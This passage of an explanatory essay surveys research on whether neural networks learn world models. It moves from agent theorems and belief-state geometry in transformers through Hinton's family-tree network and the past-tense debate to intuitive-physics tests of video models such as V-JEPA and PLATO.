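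The proof again depends on a switch in choice. Suppose that a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed with probability 0.7. The observer gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways, by finishing ten attempts with at most *r* successes or with more than *r*. The two options begin with different actions, so the robot's first action reveals its choice. The better option is "more than six" when *r* is 6, with a 65% chance, and "at most seven" when *r* is 7, with a 62% chance. The observer can conclude from where the robot switches that each attempt succeeds with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

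For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))). If an agent always achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a transition with *P* = 0.5 is at most 0.079. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, it would be at most 0.0079. For a rare transition with *P* = 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable without knowing much about rare events.

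The result doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent can act perfectly by choosing the action most likely to work, without any estimate of how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from its behaviour.

They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained violated the theorem's assumption, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the assumption is stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

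An agent that can achieve new goals may still know less than one that can adapt to a changed environment. The goal-achieving agent can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, while Richens and Everitt's adaptive agent has to know. Requiring the agent to see the complete state is also unrealistic, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments.

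Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise allows that a policy can contain a model implicitly. The observer works out each probability in the model from the agent's actions under many goals, so no single activation vector in a neural network has to contain that probability. The usual experiments, which probe a network's activations, might therefore fail to find it even in a network that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions.

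### Belief states

Language models learn by predicting text rather than by pursuing goals. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, describes what a predictor must track when it cannot see the process that generates its data. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield uses this theory to update Conant and Ashby's argument.

Suppose a machine is always in state A or state B and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. In state A it prints 0 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.3. After printing, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who knows these rules sees only the printed symbols and initially considers the two states equally likely. The machine then prints a 0.

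1. The probability that the machine was in A and printed 0 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For B it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that the machine was in A is therefore 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727.
2. The machine may have switched since then. The probability that it is now in A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.
3. The probability that the next symbol is also 0 is 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

The probabilities of the hidden states, here 0.682 and 0.318, are called a belief state. It depends on the order of the symbols, not just their counts. The probability of A is 0.404 after 0 then 1, but 0.505 after 1 then 0. The best possible predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for the future. If the description of the process has no redundant states, this amounts to tracking the belief state.

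Prediction can therefore be harder than generation. The machine has only two states, but the observer's belief state can take infinitely many values. To predict perfectly, a network needs the rules of the process, which it can store in its weights, and the current belief state, which must be recoverable from its activity. Under the theory, the network can encode the belief state in any form from which the probabilities can be calculated.

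### Looking for belief states in transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a simple code. A transformer keeps an activation vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and each layer adds to it.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief states.

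The fractal appeared in the last layer. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. The fit was almost as good when the researchers fitted the map on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so a linear map could not produce the fractal from just any set of activation vectors. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

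With both Mess3 and the two-state machine, a network could appear to track the hidden state when it only represents its next prediction. The two-state machine's chance of printing 0 is 0.3 plus half the probability of A, so the belief state can be calculated from the forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly prints two random bits followed by a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it to get the third one right. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast.

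The transformer represented these belief states distinctly. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the true belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts with an *R*² of only 0.31. No single layer contained this geometry, so the researchers had to combine the activation vectors from all the layers to recover it.

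The theory did not guarantee this result. It applies most directly to recurrent networks, which carry one running state from each symbol to the next. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols and recompute what it needs, and Shai and colleagues call the implications for transformers "much less obvious". Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear format, and finding it in the trained networks is evidence about what training produces.

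The experiments used at most five hidden states and three symbols. For a realistic board game or a natural language, the belief state would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so the network would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues did not directly test whether the network uses its belief states to carry out the updates, so the results don't show that it has a causal world model in Li and colleagues' sense.

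### Separate factors in separate subspaces

A network could compress a belief state by dividing the world into parts and tracking each part separately. If two parts are independent, the probability of each combination of their states is the product of the separate probabilities, so the network doesn't need to store the full table of combinations. That table is a tensor product, like those Smolensky used to bind fillers to roles, and it grows just as quickly.

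In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running in parallel. At each step, the five outputs together determined a single symbol out of 432. Nothing in the data showed that a symbol was a combination of five outputs. A joint representation of all the combinations needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored representation needs two for each process, or ten altogether.

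After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activation vectors. By this measure, the factored scheme should take 10 dimensions and the joint scheme 135. Transformers with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had plenty of room for the joint scheme, also tended strongly toward the factored one. The researchers then varied one process at a time to find the directions associated with it. These directions became nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those of the other processes, so a change in one process had little effect on the representation of the rest. The separation was not exact, since the dimensions for the individual processes added up to 14 while the combined data occupied 12.

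To see whether the networks would factor the world even when this made their predictions worse, the researchers sometimes replaced the true symbol with a random one. Each symbol is then good evidence about either all five processes or none of them, and if a network cannot tell which, its beliefs about the processes become correlated. A factored representation loses these correlations. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, their activity later expanded into more dimensions, and they recovered the lost accuracy.

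Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias toward dividing the world into parts. The early compression is good evidence for a bias, but the measure ignores the last 5% of the variation, which could contain some information about the correlations. In these processes, the next-symbol forecast also determines the belief state, so the experiment shows how networks arrange this information but can't show whether they keep information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

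Separate subspaces resemble the discrete constituents of a symbol structure in that one can change while the others stay the same. But each process has its own fixed subspace, and the task never requires the network to move a value from one role to another, as representing both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" does.

### Which variables a network recovers

Even a network that represents everything relevant about the world may do so in unfamiliar variables. Suppose two hidden bits, *a* and *b*, each equal to +1 or −1, generate the data. A network could represent *a* and *b*, or *a* and the product *ab*, which is +1 when the bits match. Both pairs contain the same information, since multiplying *a* by *ab* gives back *b*, so no amount of data can show which pair generated it.

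Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that a preference for simple functions can determine which representation a network learns. They write each function of the bits as a polynomial and measure its complexity by its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. Reporting *b* has degree 1 in the first representation but degree 2 in the second, where the network must multiply *a* by *ab*. Reporting whether the bits match has degree 2 in the first representation and degree 1 in the second. If all possible tasks are equally common, no representation is simpler than another on average.

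But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers those variables as the number of tasks grows without limit, though it may reorder them or flip their signs. The network needs many tasks because computing the answer to a single task directly is never more complex than computing it through a shared representation. Predicting the next word may count as many tasks at once, since different texts require different knowledge.

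The theorem also requires that some tasks have one of the hidden variables as their answer, which makes the result less surprising. Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks can be extremely rare and suspect that many settings don't need them. They also assume that the data determine the hidden variables completely, so their theorem does not cover the uncertainty that belief states describe. The "true" variables are the ones in which common tasks are simple, and a physicist may choose different ones.

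### Why training may not reach such a solution

The results about agents and optimal predictors show that a system must contain certain information if it performs well enough, but not that training will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough, because a network cannot learn the model if its training data fit several causal models equally well.

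Good but suboptimal prediction may not require a world model. After a long run of zeros from the two-state machine, the best predictor gives a 0.725 chance of another zero. A table based on only the last two symbols gives 0.690, and a longer table would come closer. Low error on typical data therefore doesn't show that a network tracks the hidden state, since a network that doesn't track it might do noticeably worse only on unusual sequences.

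Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that training finds the simplest solution, but which solution is simplest depends on the network's units. They illustrate this with networks that learn curves such as *x*² and *x*³ from examples. Networks whose units use the usual output rule can fit such a curve closely within the range of the examples but go wrong outside it, because the simplest fit they can build is not the real formula. Predictions improved considerably when Zhang and colleagues changed half of the units to output either the weighted sum of their inputs, even if negative, or its square. The same change helped a transformer predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though the original transformer had almost no error on its training data.

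## Small networks that learned concepts from examples

Geoffrey Hinton has long argued that general-purpose units can learn good representations from random starting weights, given only examples and a learning rule. In early demonstrations of distributed representations, the experimenter usually chose similar patterns for similar concepts. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton set out to show that a network could learn the patterns itself.

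Hinton now makes the same argument about language models. Wright (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton recommended starting with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", then added that the trained system has plenty of such knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people". His usual opponent is the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that people are born with a universal grammar, principles that every human language follows. *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024) transcribes several of Hinton's attacks on this view. In Dublin in 2024 he called it a "crazy theory" and said of large networks, "They just started from random weights and a lot of data." In 2023 he compared Chomsky to somebody who studies cars by asking why none has five wheels and never looks at the engine, which in Hinton's analogy stands for meaning.

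Language models are strong evidence that a system can learn grammar without innate knowledge of language, but weaker evidence about children, who hear far less language than the models are trained on. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Hinton said that the largest models learn from trillions of examples, whereas a person lives for only about two billion seconds, and that nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen. Some researchers have therefore trained models on smaller collections of text, after removing the sentences that supposedly teach a construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* explains that if a model still masters the construction, this undermines the claim that a learner needs either those sentences or innate knowledge. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed sentences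 containing phrases like "a beautiful five days", and their models still learned the pattern better than they learned altered versions of it.

Chomsky and two co-authors also objected that language models learn "impossible" languages, with rules unlike those of any human language, as easily as possible ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025). Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on artificially distorted versions of it. The models had more trouble learning the distorted versions, so the objection is at least too strong. This doesn't settle whether infants have innate knowledge of other things, such as objects.

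### The family-tree network

Hinton's 1986 network learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family had twelve members in three generations, and the two trees had the same shape. The facts were triples, such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network received the first person and the relation, and had to activate the unit for the second person. If there were two right answers, as with Colin's two aunts, it had to activate both.

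The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relations, so the input did not encode any similarity between people. The 24 person units fed into a layer of six units, too few for each person to have a separate one, and the relation units fed into another six. Both groups of six fed into a central layer of twelve units, which connected through another layer of six to the 24 output units.

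Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible questions, 1,500 times each, and then examined the weights into the six units that encoded people. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these features. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so each English person's pattern was very similar to that of the Italian in the same place in the other tree, and learning facts about one family helped the network answer questions about the other.

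No unit encoded the sex of the first person, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because the relation already fixes the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. One of the six relation units only predicted the answer's sex. The network learned the features that helped it answer its questions, which aren't necessarily the ones a person would list first.

Features like these allow what Hinton called micro-inferences. If the first person is old and the relation is "husband", the answer is probably old too, and one unit can apply this to many couples. This let the network answer some questions that were not in its training data. Hinton tested it on only eight held-out questions, four in each of two training runs that started from different random weights. It got all four right in the first run and three of four in the second. Direct associations between people would have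 favored wrong answers, because the person in each held-out question had appeared in training only with other answers.

Hinton saw the network as a way to reconcile two theories of concepts. In the feature theory, a concept is a set of features. This accounts for similarities between concepts but explains little about structured facts, such as who is whose aunt. In the structuralist theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, so knowledge is a graph with labelled links. The family network received only the links and turned them into feature vectors. The interactions between features reproduced the links, including some that were missing from its training data. Bochman (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, his notes on Hinton's lecture course, records the conclusion that the theories "need not be rivals". The network also reaches its answer in one pass through the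 layers, which Hinton likens to intuition, instead of deriving "uncle" step by step from "father" and "brother". According to the notes, how best to implement relational knowledge in a network was still an open question.

The network used one pattern for a person named in the question and a different one when the same person was the answer, which is the weakness Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised in John-agent and John-patient features. Hinton admitted that this seemed a serious flaw, but replied that role-specific patterns are useful for retrieval. To fill the gap in "c-ip", for example, it helps to look for words with *c* in first place, not words with a *c* anywhere. He suggested adding a standard pattern for each concept and a mechanism to translate it into each role, but this network had neither. It also couldn't give sensible answers about a 25th person without further training, since the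 weights from a new input unit would be random.

Hinton now describes this network as an ancestor of large language models. In a talk reported by Buntz (2024) in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, he called it a "little language model" with around 1,000 weights. In his account, large models also turn words into features, let the features interact, and use the result to predict the features of the next word. He said he had proposed the little model as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that the large ones are the best model we have of how people understand language. These claims go well beyond the 1986 paper, which called its learning procedure highly implausible as a model of learning in real brains.

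### Relations as matrices

The family network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training. Fifteen years later, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton got much better results with a simpler method. It represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. To answer a question, the system multiplies the person's vector by the relation's matrix and picks the person whose vector is closest to the result.

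Suppose a person's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for English and −1 for Italian, and the second is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The matrix for "husband" could keep the first number and reverse the sign of the second, which turns an English woman, (1, 1), into an English man, (1, −1). Picking out the right man would take more numbers. Training adjusts the vectors and matrices, which nobody sets by hand, so that each product is close to the correct person's vector and far from the others.

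The system generally completed all 112 triples in the two families correctly even when training had left out 28 of them. (Hinton's 104 questions have 112 answers because four of the children each have two aunts and two uncles.) In another task, the objects were 50 numbers and the relations were operations such as "+3" and "−2". After training on 143 of the 430 valid triples, the system got all 430 right.

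Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), also taught the system to answer "don't know" when the tree did not contain the person in question. On a larger family tree, most of its mistakes came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", so a man could be his own brother. This rule fits the training data, which don't include the fact that people aren't their own siblings.

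The same paper extends the method to sentences. One matrix transforms the left part of a phrase, another transforms the right part, and the sum represents the phrase. The word "girl" therefore contributes something different in each position, much as it would in Smolensky's tensor products, except that here the system learns both the words and the roles. Paccanaro and Hinton trained it on 20 four-word sentences in which, for instance, pretty girls could help or love but not hurt or annoy. The system then accepted all 144 sentences that obeyed these restrictions and no others. This is impressive for 20 examples, but every sentence had the same grammatical structure, and the researchers supplied the division into phrases.

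### The past-tense dispute

Many children first say "went", later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". The usual explanation was that they first memorise words and then discover a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) offered an alternative explanation based on a network that contained no rule. Its 460 input units coded a verb's sounds in overlapping groups of three and connected directly to 460 output units that coded the past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network got the irregular verbs right at first, then began to add "-ed" to them, and gradually returned to the correct forms. It also produced correct past tenses for many verbs it had not been trained on.

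Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) with a long list of objections. Four of them matter most here:

- The network started to make errors when the experimenters suddenly gave it hundreds of regular verbs. Children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly.
- It failed on many new regular verbs, sometimes bizarrely. Its past tense for "mail" was "membled".
- "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". No network that receives only sounds can get both right.
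- The network could as easily learn a rule that no language has, such as reversing the sounds of every word.

The last objection resembles Chomsky's later complaint about language models. Pinker went on to defend a mixed theory, in which people use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory, somewhat like a network, for irregular ones.

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell repeated the test in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). Their network both read a verb and produced its past tense one sound at a time, so it did not need the old coding of sounds in groups of three. It learned almost all of its training verbs, including the irregular ones, and got almost all new regular verbs right. Its preferences on invented verbs correlated with those of human speakers. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that modern networks had overcome many of Pinker and Prince's objections.

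The comparison with people did not hold up well. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater trained the same kind of network many times from different random weights and found that its agreement with human speakers varied between runs. Even when they treated each run as one participant and pooled the results, an older rule-based model matched people better. In *Inflecting When There's No Majority* (2020), McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez studied German plurals, because no single ending covers most German nouns. Speakers varied a lot in the plurals they gave to invented nouns, and used some less common endings more often for nouns that sounded unusual. The networks favoured the most common ending and did not reproduce this pattern.

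So Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network, but wrong if they meant that no network could learn the English past tense without a built-in rule. The evidence on whether people learn it the way these networks do is still poor. High accuracy also doesn't show whether training has produced something like a rule inside the network, because none of these tests examined the activation vectors.

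### Broad categories before narrow ones

Other researchers have studied the order in which a network learns concepts. Rogers and McClelland (2007), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, summarise their 2004 book on how people know the properties of things. The book's main example is a network that Rumelhart designed, much like the family-tree network. Its input is a thing and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and its output is a list of properties, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". At first, its internal patterns are nearly the same for everything. During training, the patterns for plants and animals separate first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual species.

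Young children also tend to make broad distinctions before narrow ones, and people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of concepts, tend to lose the narrow ones first. Damaging the network has a similar effect. No part of the network contains a taxonomy. The network learns broad categories first because plants and animals differ in many properties at once, so many examples push the weights in the same direction.

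Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli made this explanation exact in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They studied networks with one intermediate layer whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs. A table of things and their properties can be broken down mathematically into separate patterns, each of which groups or contrasts certain things and has a strength *s*. If *a* is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, *a* grows at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *a*). Growth is slow while *a* is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. The network learns stronger patterns sooner, in a time roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

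In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, the animals can move, and the plants have roots. Only the canary can fly, only the salmon can swim, only the oak has bark, and only the rose has petals. The pattern that all four share has a strength of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. The network learns stronger patterns faster, so it separates animals from plants in about 60% of the time it needs to separate the canary from the salmon. Between those two points, it gives both animals a score of about 0.5 for swimming, and the canary's score later falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors with children's belief that worms have bones.

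This ordering requires the intermediate layer. With these inputs, a network that connected things directly to properties would reach the same answers, but it would learn all the patterns at the same relative speed.

The order also depends on which properties the experimenter lists. Suppose we add that the canary and the rose are small and light, while the salmon and the oak are large and heavy. The contrast between small and large things then has a strength of 2.24, while the contrast between animals and plants stays at 1.73. Because the network learns the strongest contrast first, it now separates the items by size before it separates animals from plants.

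Small simulations with hand-chosen inputs can refute a claim that general-purpose units are unable to learn something, because one success is enough. They can also expose a mechanism clearly enough for somebody to prove why it works. Their main limitation is that they can't establish that ordinary experience contains the same structure in such a clean form. Hinton made the task harder by deliberately removing from his inputs any cue that might have suggested the right features, but he also supplied error-free facts already divided into person, relation and person. He acknowledged that no general theory specified how a network ought to generalise from a set of examples, so he could only show sensible generalisation in particular cases.

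### Selective units and untrained positions

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks that trained networks are evidence against the theory that inspired them. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, disputes two separate claims that he attributes to connectionists such as Rumelhart and McClelland: that all knowledge is distributed, and that thinking does not use symbols.

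Against the first, Bowers cites many studies that found single units in trained networks that respond very selectively. A network trained on *War and Peace* and computer code had a unit that switched on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Other researchers searched for images that most strongly activated a particular unit in an image network, and got recognisable lighthouses. Bowers and his colleagues found that networks learned distributed representations when they had to recall one word at a time, but local ones when they had to recall several words together. He argues that adding distributed patterns together can produce a blend from which the originals can't be recovered, and that selective units avoid this.

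These findings refute the claim that training always produces distributed representations. But Bowers calls a unit local if it is most active for one meaningful category, even if it also responds weakly to related things. By that standard, Hinton's nationality unit is close to a local representation of being Italian, although it is also one of six units in the distributed representation of every person. So a unit can be local for a feature and also part of a distributed code for the things that have that feature. A unit's selectivity also doesn't show that the network depends on it. Showing that requires intervening on the unit.

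His second argument is about what he calls generalisation outside the training space. Somebody who learns to repeat "one" and "two" can also repeat any other word, or say "duck" on seeing a picture of a duck. Symbolic theorists predicted that networks without variables would fail at this, and Bowers argues that apparent successes came from tests that were too easy. One network could recall six-letter lists, over 99.9% of which were new to it, but its training had included every letter in every position. When researchers kept a certain letter out of first position during training, the network did poorly on lists that began with that letter. For the same reason, a network that learns "cow" as *c* in first position, *o* in second and *w* in third cannot recognise the word in "browncow".

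Larger networks had similar trouble. Graves and colleagues reported in 2016 that standard networks failed to apply what they had learned on one graph to another, such as a map of the London Underground, until the researchers added an external memory that the network could read and write. Bowers considers this memory a symbolic system and remarks that Fodor could have written the researchers' reasons for adding it.

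Bowers was writing before large language models, which can easily repeat an invented word that never occurred in their training data. The failures he describes therefore don't apply to all trained networks. But large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to retrieve information from earlier positions in the text. The plain layered networks of the 1980s lacked this mechanism, so the success of transformers doesn't show that larger versions of those networks would have succeeded too.

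## Networks trained on a child's view, on video and in simulated worlds

Hinton gave his family-tree network facts that he had already divided into people and relations, but the light that reaches a baby's eyes doesn't come divided into objects. Many psychologists doubt that a general-purpose learner could work out the division on its own. Researchers have tested this by training networks on video, including some from cameras that small children wore on their heads.

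### The case for built-in knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people have, from birth or very soon after, separate specialised systems for dealing with objects, agents, number and space. She calls these systems core knowledge. The object system treats the world as containing solid bodies that hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another by contact. An infant with this system can learn about particular objects without first discovering that objects exist.

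Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an object disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the space between. By two and a half months, infants look longer at this than at an object that moves continuously. Even infants this young have already had several hundred hours of visual experience, so newborn animals are better evidence. Piloto and colleagues acknowledge that some species seem to have basic physical concepts from birth.

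Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that an AI system should build causal models of the world instead of only recognising patterns, and that it needs intuitive theories of physics and of other minds to start from. One of their examples was a network that had practised each Atari game for about 900 hours, compared with about two hours for the human players. They left open whether infants inherit these theories or learn them in their first months. A network that learned intuitive physics from video would therefore count against the claim that such knowledge has to be innate, but not against their claim that later learning depends on it.

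### Words from one child's camera

Lake was also the senior author of *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested how much a network could learn without such theories. The study used 61 hours of head-camera recordings from a boy called Sam, made when he was 6 to 25 months old. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

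One part of the network turned a still frame into a vector, and another turned written words into a vector in the same space. Training moved the vector for a frame closer to the vector for what somebody was saying at that moment, and further from the vectors for other utterances. To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames and took the frame with the closest vector as its answer. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same network trained on randomly paired frames and utterances did hardly better than guessing. The original network could also match words to some pictures that looked quite different from Sam's surroundings, though less reliably.

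Jess Sullivan, a psychologist who helped collect the recordings, said that the result "really does shake up my worldview". The result is good evidence that a child could learn the names of many visible things by association. But the network's task was easier than Sam's in some respects, because the researchers transcribed the speech, so the network didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. The training method also assumes that people tend to talk about what is in view. Sam's knowledge may also have improved the data, since he pointed the camera at whatever interested him, and adults often name what a child is looking at.

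The test also doesn't show whether the network represented a ball as a solid object that continues to exist when hidden behind a sofa. The network learned from separate still frames, which contain no motion.

### Surprise and the network with built-in objects

Tests of a network's physical knowledge usually copy experiments on infants. In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers run a network on two matched videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and measure how badly it predicts each. They call the prediction error "surprise" and count the network as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video.

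The two videos have to be very similar, or the network could succeed for some irrelevant reason. Piloto and colleagues started with two possible videos, one in which a ball rolls behind two pillars and one with no ball. The videos look the same while the ball is hidden, so the researchers cut both at that point and swapped the endings. This made two impossible videos, one in which the ball vanishes and one in which a ball appears from nowhere. Together, the impossible videos contain exactly the same frames and pairs of neighbouring frames as the possible ones, so a network can't detect them by noticing a bad cut.

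The researchers gave their network, PLATO, a lot of help with objects. For every frame, they supplied an outline of each object and matched it to the same object in the previous frame. PLATO represented each object as a separate vector of 16 numbers and had a built-in component for computing how objects affect one another. It learned what objects look like and how they move by training on 300,000 simulated videos, none of which showed the test events. For comparison, the researchers built a version with one vector for the whole scene and about four million more adjustable weights.

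| Concept tested | PLATO | Version without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | 68% | 51% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the version without objects failed on three of the five concepts. PLATO also failed before training, so the outlines and tracking weren't enough by themselves. After training on 28 hours of video, it averaged about 75% accuracy. It also scored between 77% and 97% on another group's test, which included unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins.

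These results support a compromise in which the learner starts with objects and learns their physics, but they don't show that built-in objects are necessary. In an informal earlier experiment, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two designs when the training videos resembled the test videos. The object vectors may therefore act mainly as an inductive bias, which matters most when a network has to generalise far beyond its training examples.

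### Learning physics without built-in objects

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that receives ordinary video with no outlines or tracking. During training, the researchers hide part of a video. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a predictor uses them to predict the vectors of the hidden part. V-JEPA doesn't have to predict pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

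On matched pairs from three existing tests, V-JEPA was right 98%, 66% and 62% of the time. A network that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues concluded that intuitive physics doesn't require hard-wired core knowledge. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports similar results with a different training method, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact details of V-JEPA's training.

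V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but it was close to chance in most of the tests of solidity and collisions. The researchers suggest that collisions are too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

They also found that 128 hours of unique video were enough for over 70% accuracy on every concept in one of the tests. But training always lasted for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the network went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times and had far more total viewing time than an infant.

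V-JEPA still had some built-in structure. Its designers divided video into blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep, and trained it to predict hidden blocks from visible ones. This design relies on two assumptions, that nearby pixels belong together and that the visible part of a scene is informative about the rest. Both are much weaker than Spelke's principles, and neither is about objects.

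### Harder tests

The 98% result did not carry over to a more realistic test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses lifelike scenes in which the camera sometimes moves and objects stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA scored 54%, and its successor V-JEPA 2, which had scored 87% on the older test, scored 58%. People scored 96%. Part of the problem may be memory, since V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time and can't detect that an object is missing once the frames that showed it have left its input.

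In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from Sam and two other children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and they suggested that a learner may also need information about its own movements. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% after training on over a million hours of video. The evidence for their suggestion is therefore weak, because a test on which every network is near chance can't show which training data are better.

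Easier tests are more informative here. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained V-JEPA on a larger collection of head-camera video. This network scored near 50% on PLATO's videos and only in the mid-50s on the older test that V-JEPA had nearly solved. But counting repeats, the head-camera network trained on 2.7 million clips, while the larger V-JEPA trained on 277 million clips of internet video. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the child's view or the shorter training caused the low scores.

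Xu and Cai also checked whether the extra error occurred where the impossible event was visible. For an early version of their network, they compared the error over the whole picture with the error in the relevant patches. The two measures produced different answers on 29% of the pairs. In an extreme case, a network trained on the three children's video scored about 80% on continuous motion by the whole-picture measure but 54% by the local one. Some correct answers therefore came from prediction errors in irrelevant parts of the scene.

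An experiment with a falling ball shows that the surprise measure can be misleading. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) placed either a solid platform or a gap below the ball, and the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. It should stop on the platform and fall through the gap, but V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases. When the researchers classified every clip with an error above a fixed threshold as impossible, they were right 81% of the time with the gap and 27% with the platform.

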